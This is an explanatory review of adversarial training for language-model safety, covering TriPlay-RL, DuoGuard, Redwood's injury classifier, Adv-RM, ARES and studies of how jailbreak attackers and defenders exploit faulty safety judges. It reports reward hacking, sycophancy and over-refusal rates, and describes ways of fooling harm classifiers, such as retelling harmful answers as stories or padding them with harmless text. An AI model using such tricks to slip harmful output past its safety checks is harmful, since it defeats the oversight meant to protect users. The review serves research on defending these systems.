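Tan and colleagues tested attackers from different rounds by having each disguise the same 1,125 base prompts, which Qwen3-8B had written. Over 16 rounds, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose against all three target models, from 21.84% to 67.75% on Qwen3-8B, from 13% to 32% on a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and from 60% to 90% on Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B.

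Training against several defenders made the attacker more successful. After four rounds, an attacker that had faced all of them succeeded 64.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.1% for one that had faced only the defender being trained. The gaps on the other two targets were six and eight points. OpenAI found the same with GPT-Red, at a far larger scale and with fixed reward functions.

The defenders improved as well. Over ten rounds, attack success against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, which draws its categories from regulations and company policies. Attack success against the smaller defenders also fell, with some fluctuation. Safety training often reduces a model's general ability, but here the losses were small. Across three model sizes and four tests of coding,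 science, mathematics and instruction-following, seven of the 12 scores rose slightly and five fell, by at most 2.2 points.

Those tests don't measure over-refusal. The reward for safe guidance should discourage it, but a model that can solve competition mathematics can still refuse a harmless question about kitchen knives.

The version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, reports gains of 20% to 50% for the attacker and 10% to 30% for the defender. Its abstract gives no figure for the judge and mentions only a continuous refinement of "fine-grained judgment ability".

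### A judge that is right 56% of the time

The preprint gives figures for the judge, which differ greatly by model size. The last two columns below show a calculation of how much of the defender's reward would remain if the judge's mistakes were purely random.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ten rounds | Reward surviving, before | Reward surviving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% | 22% | 34% |
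| 8 billion | 54.9% | 64.3% | 32% | 46% |
| 14 billion | 97.0% | 98.2% | 96% | 97% |

The calculation goes as follows. Let the judge be right with probability a, and let its mistakes fall equally on the two wrong classes. A safe and helpful answer then gets +1 with probability a, and 0 or −1 with probability (1 − a)/2 each. Its average reward is

$$a-\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{3a-1}{2}$$

A harmful answer gets the negative of this on average, and a refusal gets 0. At 56.2% accuracy, the three averages are −0.34, 0 and +0.34, compared with −1, 0 and +1 for a perfect judge, so they are still in the right order. A judge that is wrong almost half the time can therefore still move training in the right direction, though slowly, because random mistakes cancel out over many examples. The averages all become 0 only when accuracy falls to 33%, where the judge is guessing among three classes.

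Real mistakes are rarely random, though, and their pattern can't be seen from accuracy alone. A judge could correctly label every refusal and 69% of helpful answers, but label every harmful answer as helpful. If the three classes were equally common, it would also be right 56% of the time. A defender trained on its verdicts would learn that harmful answers always earn the top reward.

The 4-billion-parameter judge's errors probably follow a pattern, given how Tan and colleagues built their test. They had Qwen3-8B write a helpful answer, a harmful answer and a refusal for each benchmark prompt. A second automated system then labelled the answers again. They kept only the answers on which both labels agreed, and experts checked the resulting 3,000 examples. The instructions required at least 600 characters for helpful and harmful answers and at most 100 words for refusals, so refusals should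 have been easy to spot by length alone. But if the judge had spotted all of them, its overall score of 48.2% would mean that it got only 22% of the remaining answers right (again assuming equal classes), which is worse than guessing at random between "harmful" and "helpful".

So the small judges probably failed for some reason other than the subtlety of the judgements. They may have consistently confused two classes. They may also have lost points for not producing the required output, a structured record with exactly two fields. Either problem would help explain the odd jump from 55% to 97% between neighbouring sizes of one model family. If formatting was the problem, part of the improvement from training is in formatting.

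A control experiment can separate the effects of random mistakes from those of patterned ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which studies what models learn from a language model that grades their answers to trivia questions, includes training runs with a random grader matched to the real one. If a model trained with the real grader does worse than one trained with the matched random grader, the pattern of the mistakes is causing harm beyond what their number alone would cause. TriPlay-RL's small judges would be good candidates for the same test.

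The 14-billion-parameter judge raises a different doubt. Training reduced its mistakes from 90 to 54 on 3,000 examples, so the best defender in the study trained with a judge that was nearly perfect on this test from the start and hardly changed on it. It is therefore difficult to credit the judge's training for the defender's success. However, the test consists of clear-cut answers that Qwen3-8B was instructed to write, filtered to remove disagreement. It contains none of the answers that a trained defender gives to a trained attacker, where a co-trained judge should outperform a frozen one.

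### What keeps the attacks varied

The preprint's best controlled evidence concerns the attacker. Tan and colleagues removed the closed loop, the diversity penalty, or both. Without the loop, only the attacker trains, and the defender and judge stay fixed. The researchers then drew 1,000 prompts from each attacker and scored their variety as one minus the average of their similarity in wording and their similarity in meaning. A score of 1 would mean that the prompts had nothing in common.

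| Training | Variety | Success on Nemotron-Nano-8B | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and diversity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without the loop or the diversity penalty, the attacker found one template that beat the weaker model, Nemotron-Nano, almost every time and used it repeatedly. This attacker scored best on Nemotron-Nano but was useless against Llama. (The accompanying text gives its success rate on Llama as 2.8%, but in the table that figure belongs to the attacker trained with only the diversity penalty.) The loop increased variety far more than the penalty did: removing the loop reduced the variety score by 0.432, compared with 0.074 for removing the penalty.

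The preprint describes the full method as achieving high success against both models, which overstates a result of 6.6%, particularly as Llama-3.1-8B was one of the defenders the attacker had trained against. Still, 6.6% is 33 times the figure for the attacker with neither safeguard, and an attacker with many tricks is more useful to a developer than one with a single, very effective trick.

This experiment can't show whether training the judge matters, because "the loop" here means training both the defender and the judge, and the results don't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues kept their judge fixed throughout, and their attacker also kept its variety only when the defender trained. Training the defender is therefore enough to produce the effect. Training the judge might add to it, but the simplest reading of the table is that most of the effect came from training the defender.

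### The run that is missing

The January preprint includes no ablation that freezes the judge while the attacker and defender keep training. Comparing such a run with full three-way training would directly test the case for training all three together, because the runs would differ only in whether the judge learns.

The claim that co-training resists reward hacking has little evidence behind it. The published code's description lists "strong resistance to reward hacking" among the judge's results, next to the rising accuracy curves, but accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary answers doesn't measure resistance to hacking. Qwen3-8B wrote those answers before any defender had been trained against the judge, so a judge can improve on them and still have a blind spot that the defender has learned to exploit.

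A useful version of the experiment would start two runs from the same weights, one with the judge frozen and one with the judge training. People would then label a sample of exchanges from the final round of each, without knowing which run they came from. If co-training works as its advocates hope, the trained judge's verdicts should match the human labels more closely than the frozen judge's do, and the human labels should show that the defender trained alongside it is safer. Scoring the co-trained run's final exchanges with the frozen judge would also help show how far they had drifted from text it could judge accurately.

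This would take little new engineering. The code has settings for how many steps each role trains per round and for substituting fixed reward or judge models. Human labels would be the main expense, and a few hundred would be enough for an initial test.

The limitations Tan and colleagues list include starting all three roles from the same base model and not analyzing whether the three-way game has a stable outcome. They suggest that one model might improve too fast for the others and disrupt the training.

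### A classifier trained against its own attacker

An older and simpler system is designed solely to train the judge. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a safety classifier called DuoGuard against a generator that writes examples to fool it, with no defender. The classifier is meant to filter a product's traffic in English, French, German and Spanish, and the method aims to make up for the shortage of labelled data in the last three.

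The process starts with about two million labeled examples from public datasets, 81% of them in English. For each one, the generator (an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training) writes eight new examples in a chosen language, with instructions to keep harmful examples harmful and harmless ones harmless. Each new example inherits the original's label. Deng and colleagues add the new examples that the classifier gets wrong to its training data and retrain it from scratch on the enlarged set. They also train the generator to prefer examples that fooled the classifier over examples that didn't.

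In TriPlay-RL, an error in the judge can reward the attacker just as a real success would. DuoGuard deliberately rewards its generator for finding errors in the judge, a classifier, and each error becomes a training example that corrects the classifier.

This method works only if the inherited labels are right, but the generator can turn a harmful example into a harmless one that keeps the harmful label. When the classifier correctly calls the new text safe, the loop counts that as an error, and the next classifier learns to flag harmless text. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues also rely on a fixed judge to choose the classifier's training examples. The judge is the untrained version of the generator, and it rates every new example for harm from 1 to 5. They keep examples rated 1 or 2 if the original was harmless and 3 or more if it was harmful, and drop any that differ from the original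 by more than 200 characters.

The objective is a two-player game:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The classifier, with weights θ, is trained to give the inherited label y a high probability, and the generator, with weights φ, is trained to make that probability low. The last term penalises the generator for moving away from its starting point p_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that alternating updates converge to it at a steady rate if β is large enough.

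"Large enough" turns out to be very large. The proof requires

$$\frac{4}{\beta\,\delta\,\alpha\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}<1$$

where γ is the lowest probability that the classifier may give to either label, so at most ½. The constant α is the lowest probability with which the generator produces any possible text, so it can't exceed one divided by the number of possible texts. The third constant, δ, is close to 1 when β is large. With only 1,000 possible texts, β would have to be above 8,000 even in the most favourable case, and real language has vastly more texts than that. At such values the generator barely moves. The experiments used a β of 0.01. Training may well settle anyway, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would. It also takes the inherited labels as correct throughout.

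DuoGuard did well for its size, as measured by F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful examples caught. With half a billion parameters, it averaged 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a classifier 16 times as large. It averaged between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other three languages. The data also worked for a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 75.7 in English after training on examples selected for fooling the smaller one.

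The averages hide differences between the six English benchmarks. LlamaGuard3 beat DuoGuard on two of them, XSTest (88.4 against 82.3) and OpenAI's moderation set (79.0 against 70.8). DuoGuard's starting data included the training portions of two others, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and it won both by about 16 points. Deng and colleagues removed test examples from the training data, but training on text from the same source, labelled in the same way, still gives a classifier an advantage on a benchmark.

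The experiment's evidence for training a judge and its attacker together has the same gap as TriPlay-RL's. French, German and Spanish scores rose substantially after the first round, but that round also changed the mix of languages, with only 13% of the generated examples in English. An untrained generator could have supplied the same languages in the same proportions, and Deng and colleagues report no run with one.

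## The case for repairing the judge between rounds

Deng and colleagues retrained DuoGuard on each batch of its mistakes, but their system had no defender. Staged repair adds this retraining to a red-teaming loop, and developers test the retrained judge before the defender trains against it. TriPlay-RL, by contrast, updates its judge last in each round.

The case for repairing the judge between rounds is largely practical. While training is paused, a developer can run the old and new judges on the same labelled answers to see which errors the update fixed and which it introduced. The developer can then discard a bad update before it affects the defender.

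### Retraining on whatever got through

The practice is older than language models. Spammers reword a message until it gets past the filter, and the obvious response is to add the reworded message to the training data, labelled as spam, and train again. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this habit into a procedure called RAD and worked out what it achieves:

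1. Train a classifier on the data.
2. For each malicious example, use a model of the attacker to find the altered version that best evades the current classifier.
3. Add every altered version that isn't already in the data, still labelled malicious.
4. Repeat until the attacker model produces nothing new.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 passes.

Let β stand for the classifier's weights and O(β, x) for the attacker's best alteration of a malicious example x. The developer wants a low adversarial risk, meaning the classifier's total loss after the attacker has responded:

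$$L_A(\beta)=\sum_{i\,\text{harmless}}\ell\big(g_\beta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i\,\text{malicious}}\ell\big(g_\beta(O(\beta,x_i)),+1\big)$$

Here g is the classifier's verdict and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. (Both this loss and the next also include a penalty on large weights, omitted here.) Minimising L_A directly is hard because the attacker's response changes whenever β does, and an earlier method that tried could handle only 10 to 30 features. RAD minimises the ordinary training loss L_N on the enlarged data instead. If β̂ is the classifier it ends with, then

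$$\min_\beta L_A(\beta)\;\le\;L_A(\hat\beta)\;\le\;L_N(\hat\beta)$$

The proof is short. RAD stops only when the attacker model has no new attacks to add, so the best attacks on β̂ are already in the training data. L_N includes the loss on all of them and on other malicious examples. Because no loss is negative, a low training loss at the end guarantees a low loss against this attacker. Li and colleagues state the result as a bound on the lowest achievable risk, but the middle term, from their proof, is the useful one because it concerns the classifier the developer actually has.

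The guarantee covers only the attacks that O finds. Finding the best evasion is computationally intractable for many attack models, so O has to approximate it, and real attackers may search better than O does. Li and colleagues extend the bound to a search that sometimes misses the best attack by adding an error term that grows with the misses. The procedure must also keep every example it adds, because the bound no longer holds if they are dropped or reweighted to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

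The set-up also assumes that altered spam is still spam. That assumption doesn't carry over to harm judging, because rewriting a harmful answer may make it harmless, as happened with some of DuoGuard's generated examples.

### Three rounds against an injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried the same approach with people as the attackers. Dinan and colleagues had done something similar in 2019 for a classifier of offensive speech. Redwood trained a classifier to detect whether anyone is injured in a one-sentence continuation of a story, starting with 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, and then attacked and retrained it three times. Contractors first wrote snippets by hand that got past the classifier. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones. In the last round, contractors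 used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Human labellers checked the data at every stage.

Retraining doubled the work of breaking the classifier. With the tool, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26, and without it from 20 to 44. Performance on ordinary snippets held steady, with every version missing two or three of 2,447 injuries. (The threshold was strict, and about a quarter of harmless snippets failed it too.)

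Later that year Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), called the team's original announcement too positive in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury.

dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the team's own attacks, without necessarily becoming more robust elsewhere. Many contractors had found a simple trick and repeated it, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. The post recommends many small batches, with retraining after each, so that old tricks stop working and contractors have to look elsewhere. That is an argument for staged repair, but with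 far more stages than Redwood used.

### Where two reward models disagree

Paying people to label every attack is expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace the human label with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target model R₁ scores highly and the second model R₂ scores very low:

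$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives an ordinary model's answers to prompt x, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Suppose λ is 10 and T(x) is 0. An answer that scores 1 with R₁ and −2 with R₂ gives the attacker a reward of 21, while one that scores 2 with both gives it −18. The attacker therefore does best with answers that R₁ scores a little above average and R₂ scores very low.

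Disagreement is usually a poor guide to quality. In a test that used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70). Adv-RM therefore keeps only answers whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal.

The search found crude errors in well-regarded reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's models rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and another rewarded text without punctuation. Depending on the model, human annotators agreed in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked that the high-scoring answer was worse.

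Bukharin and colleagues repair the target by pairing each bad answer with an ordinary answer that R₁ scored above average and marking the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that model. Because the data accumulates, each new model also trains on earlier exploits. Adding more pairs made the results worse, which they attribute to the attacks being too similar. But RAD's guarantee doesn't apply when they select only about 1,000 pairs, because its bound requires every successful attack to be in the data.

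### What a failed attack proves

Bukharin and colleagues stop after two rounds, when the attack no longer works. This resembles RAD's stopping rule, but the theory behind RAD holds only if the attacker model finds the best available attack. Adv-RM's attacker is one training recipe applied to one 8-billion-parameter model, so its failure may reflect the attacker's limits as much as the reward model's robustness. Missing punctuation and stray gibberish are also the kind of telltale sign that dmz had in mind.

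The attacker gets no reward for finding an answer that both reward models overrate, because the models don't disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, say it explains Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, training with an unrepaired reward model produced a sycophancy rate of 67.6%. Adv-RM lowered the rate to 47.6%. Retraining the reward model on exploits from a different kind of attacker lowered it to 43.1%, which suggests that Adv-RM's search missed some errors.

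Better evidence for Adv-RM comes from the training that followed. A chat model trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. Such training is also a search for the reward model's errors, and the repair had not used it. Adv-RM needs about three times the computing power of the standard process, however, and the improvement was in general answer quality. On the safety portion of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the repaired model scored 85.1% and the ordinary one 85.4%.

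Mathematics offers a more reliable source of labels than disagreement. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a scorer that checks each step of a solution. A generator takes a correct step and tries to turn it into a wrong one that the scorer will accept. It earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the scorer catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. An algorithm decides whether the step is still correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The two models take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the scorer's data is correct steps, and the rest comes from current and past versions of the generator.

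Juneja and colleagues report that the finished scorer raised the accuracy of the models it guided by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest trained alternative, though a plain average of their benchmark scores gives about 2.3. They also used it as the reward for training a 12-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on one test rose from 76.8% to 86.8%. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to 80.0%. They finished the scorer before using it as a reward, as staged repair recommends, in a field where reference solutions exist.

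### Which part failed?

ARES applies staged repair to harm. Liang and colleagues start with a 1.7-billion-parameter defender and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The attacker is a language model prompted to combine a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic into a plausible request. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer to each request, so ARES can test the reward model even when the defender refuses.

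A separate judge model scores the defender's own answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5. Together the two tests sort each attempt into one of four cells:

| | Reward model scores harm low | Reward model scores harm high |
|---|---|---|
| Defender refuses | No failure | Type A: reward model only |
| Defender answers harmfully | Type B: defender only | Type C: both |

The search adapts as it goes. After 500 rounds of uniform sampling, each ingredient of a successful attack becomes more likely to appear again. If w is its current weight, the new weight is

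$$w'=\min\Big(w\cdot\Big[1+0.2\,\tfrac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5}+0.2\,\min\big(\tfrac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},1\big)\Big],\;0.15\Big)$$

where s_judge is the judge's harm score and s_rm is the reward model's score. The increase is largest, at 40%, when the answer is as harmful as possible and the reward model likes it best, so the search drifts towards type C. The cap of 0.15 keeps any single ingredient from taking over. Adaptive sampling mattered a good deal: the final defender answered safely on 95% of HarmBench requests, compared with 88% when the search sampled uniformly throughout.

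### Why the scorer comes first

In a hypothetical type C failure during training, the defender writes four answers to a disguised request, one harmful and three refusals. The faulty reward model gives the harmful answer 8 points and each refusal 4. ARES uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average, here 5, without dividing by the spread. The harmful answer gets an advantage of +3 and each refusal gets −1, so training on this prompt makes the defender more harmful. If the repaired model scores the harmful answer at 0 and each refusal still at 4, the average drops to 3, so the harmful answer gets −3 and each refusal gets +1.

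The prompt is identical in both cases, so collecting more attacks would not help while the reward model scores responses incorrectly. Training on more type C prompts would only teach the defender to produce harmful responses. The original reward model already scores type B failures correctly, so it can be used to train the defender on them without repair. The benefit of repairing the reward model first therefore depends on how many failures are type C. The defender would still need training after the repair, because repairing the reward model does not change the defender's weights.

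Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model on type A and type C failures, mixed with two public datasets. HelpSteer2 covers general helpfulness, and FalseReject covers harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They then train the defender on the prompts from type B and type C failures, mixed with the same two datasets. Finding 4,000 failures took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the two repairs took four hours.

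They also tested the reward model on RewardBench before and after the repair. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on a difficult set of requests that a model should refuse, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Its chat and reasoning scores barely changed. A developer who pauses between the two repairs can see a tradeoff like this before the defender learns from the repaired reward model.

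### From 63.5% to 4.3%

When Liang and colleagues attacked the original system, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure. After the repair, a second round of red-teaming found failures in only 4.3%. They say most of the remaining failures involved complex reasoning or requests where people could reasonably disagree about the harm, and they argue that removing these failures too would make the defender overcautious.

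A reward model and defender trained on one style of attack should do well when the same framework attacks again, so the fall is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The public benchmarks are more informative, because their requests come from elsewhere. Safe answers rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT. A second attacker model, from a different family, produced nearly the same results. Liang and colleagues note that ARES isn't designed to stop attacks that append strings of optimised text, and it covers only single-turn conversations.

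Over-refusal stayed modest. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original model wrongly refused 11%. Initial training on helpfulness brought this down to 7%, and the ARES repair raised it to 10%. The mixture of data did most of the work here:

| Repair data | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Wrong refusals, XSTest | General knowledge, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 97% | 10% | 56% |
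| Without HelpSteer2 | 96% | 14% | 51% |
| Without FalseReject | 99% | 19% | 54% |

Leaving out FalseReject improved safety by two points but nearly doubled the wrong refusals. A developer who repaired a judge using only the harms it had missed would probably see a similar result, because every new example would push the scores in the same direction.

### A comparison the experiments almost make

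If repairing the scorer first helps, the same attacks should improve a defender more when the repaired scorer supplies the reward. Liang and colleagues don't test this directly, but two of their experiments can be compared. In one, they tested ARES against other methods of generating attacks and, for fairness, trained only the defender, using the original reward model. In the other, they varied the amount of data in the full repair.

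| What they repaired | Attack data | Safe answers, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 75% |
| Defender only | 3,000 prompts | 86% |
| Reward model, then defender | 2,000 samples | 91% |
| Reward model, then defender | 4,000 samples | 95% |

Full repair did better with 2,000 samples than defender-only repair did with 3,000, as the argument predicts. Full repair had less data, so the difference in quantity can't explain the result. The gap in the defender's training data may be even larger than these totals suggest, because type A failures go only to the reward model and leave fewer prompts for the defender.

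Both sets of attacks came from ARES's own search, but the repaired reward model had also trained on HelpSteer2 and FalseReject. That extra training may have improved it in ways unrelated to the errors ARES found, which could explain some of the result. To settle this, someone would have to train the defender twice on the same failures and the same mixture, once with each reward model.

The figures also depend on a judge that ARES never repaired. This separate model scored answers from 0 to 5, and its weights and instructions stayed the same throughout. Its scores determined what counted as a defender failure during the search, and Liang and colleagues calculated the final safety rates using an LLM judge with the same rubric. If this judge misses a certain kind of harm, the search may not find it, the repair won't correct it, and the final score won't show it.

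In ARES, three security researchers reviewed 100 answers from the search and agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed almost as often. But those answers came from the defender before its repair, and a trained defender writes differently. ARES therefore still depends on a fixed judge, though it now does so for the search and the grading instead of the reward. This is an improvement because the defender no longer trains directly on that judge's errors.

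### How long a repair lasts

The defender starts searching the repaired scorer for new errors as soon as training resumes. Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a model in training can eventually get around. Their alternative is an "Auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and cuts the reward when it detects an exploit. It lowered the sycophancy rate to 36.4%, compared with 43.1% for retraining. They attribute this to continuous checking, but the Auditor's weights are frozen while the main model trains, so it is also a one-time fix. Its advantage may come from reading internal activations, or from the many rounds it spent learning to catch an attacker trying to evade it.

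*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a single repair. It studies counselling conversations in which a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scores a chatbot's replies. During a first run, a language model read samples of the replies and listed 20 recurring faults that the reward model seemed to encourage. The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs, each containing a reply with at least one of these faults and a better reply to the same prompt. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, retrained the reward model and started again.

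The repair didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. The new reward model's scores kept rising while an outside measure of counselling quality rose and then fell, as in the first run, though most of the exploits were new. Accuracy on the reward model's own test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so that test didn't indicate how the new model would fare.

The choice of better replies may have contributed. Each one had to be free of the listed habits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. A reply with an unlisted exploit could easily meet both conditions, and it would then have been labeled as preferred in the retraining data. Adv-RM runs a similar risk when it uses the model under repair to choose its preferred answers.

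Baldo and colleagues conclude that corrections have to continue during training. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a penalty for each listed habit, and a language model looks for new habits every five steps. The experiment is strong evidence against repairing a scorer once and then training for a long time. It doesn't test the small batches and frequent retraining that dmz recommends. Neither does ARES, which repaired its reward model once and trained its defender for an hour and a half.

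## How far players exploit a fixed judge

In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, a counselling chatbot found new exploits after the researchers had repaired its reward model. If attackers and defenders exploit harm judges in the same way, a fixed judge's scores will drift away from actual harm, and the case for retraining it will be much stronger. If they mostly don't, retraining adds work and risk for little benefit.

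### False successes

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against a well-defended model, and 20 of the answers are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 answers, it adds 49 false successes. The judge then reports 67 successes, and 73% of the attacker's rewards go to attempts that failed.

The longer an attacker searches, the more likely it is to find a false success. If the judge has a false positive rate of 1%, 100 independent tries at one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. If the defender actually complies once in 1,000 tries, the same 100 tries have only about a 10% chance of producing a real one.

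A real judge that mislabels one answer will probably mislabel similar ones, so its errors aren't independent. If the judge errs whenever an answer has some feature, the attacker can learn to elicit that feature. The attacker can't learn from random errors, because repeating an attempt won't reliably repeat the reward.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested what attacks find in practice. It used 100 HarmBench requests and five attacks on four open models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. Two of the attacks could exploit a judge's errors. Best-of-N sampling tries many variations and picks an answer that the judge flags, while GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's feedback to optimise a string of characters added to the prompt. The other three count as independent of the judge: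 direct requests, the original GCG, which optimises the string without a judge, and PAIR. (PAIR is a doubtful case, since the paper also describes it as refining prompts with a safety judge's feedback.)

An automated judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful. The human raters agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless.) Four other judges scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did little better than guessing. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% for those of a larger Gemma model.

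Correcting for false positives changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one. Judge feedback may also have made answers harder to judge. JailJudge was best at telling Llama's harmful answers from its harmless ones when the attack was GCG, but did slightly worse than guessing when it was GCG-REINFORCE. This is consistent with optimisation exploiting errors that judges share, but it is only one comparison on one model.

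The near-chance accuracy comes from a deliberately hard set of answers. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT on everything would flag the whole balanced subset and score 50%, even if it recognised every ordinary refusal. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed, so the study also provides little evidence about false negatives. But an attacker earns its reward from flagged answers, so the hard set is the relevant one for training.

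Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. The average of several judges' scores had no clear correlation with human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimously wrong. The researchers also selected answers that three judges had all got wrong and tested the remaining judge on them. Three of the judges tested this way were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on these answers. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed roughly the same. Such shared errors are a problem for voting panels like TriPlay-RL's, at least on answers that have already fooled one judge.

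The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as broken. If a share p of flagged answers is truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of K flagged answers is harmful is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With the 18 real successes out of 67 above, p is 27%, so a single flagged answer has a 27% chance of being really harmful. With five independent flagged answers, the chance that at least one is really harmful rises to 79%. If all five repeat the same exploit, the chance is still 27%.

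Attackers trained on noisy judges also find real harm. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applied this correction to its own attack after people relabelled the flagged answers. The success rate fell, but the optimised attack still produced clearly more harm than the method it built on. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) acknowledges the risk of reward hacking but reports that human ratings largely agreed with its automated scores.

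*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed cases of false reward at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which trains an attacker against a financial-services system with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the judge. In 274 cases, the judge credited a win, but its explanation suggested that the attacker had achieved something other than its goal. One author reviewed all 274 and found that the attacker had missed its goal every time. A specialised classifier called Jev rejected 223 of these wins, so another judge could have caught most of them. Jev rejected about a third of Opus's credited wins overall. The researchers picked cases that already looked suspicious, so the count doesn't show how common such errors are. They also caution that a grading error isn't evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it.

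### Harmful answers that pass

The defender gains from the opposite error, a harmful answer that the judge marks as safe. How strongly training favours such answers depends on the reward for refusing. In the Microsoft loop, a refusal and a wrongly passed answer to a harmful request can both receive the full reward, so the defender has no reason to prefer either. Self-RedTeam rewards the refusal more if the judge recognises the request as harmful, while TriPlay-RL gives a higher reward to a harmful answer that passes as helpful guidance. Rewarding helpful answers more than refusals reduces over-refusal, but it also gives the defender more to gain from this kind of error.

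Eiras and colleagues had a model retell 100 answers as stories. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the original answers but only 39 of the retold ones. A defender that learned only to answer with stories would therefore appear to have cut the attack success rate from 55% to 39%, while giving as many harmful answers as before.

Writing the answers as stories affected other judges differently. The share of harmful answers missed rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer but flagged more harmless answers. Reformatting the answers as bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

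Eiras and colleagues also attacked the judges directly, by adding text to the answers without removing anything harmful. When they put harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers, though it had missed only one of the originals and had been the most accurate of the four judges. Llama Guard's misses rose from 4% to 28%, and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 90%. The HarmBench classifier still missed 12%, but adding a long enough harmless passage to the end of the answers raised that to 94%.

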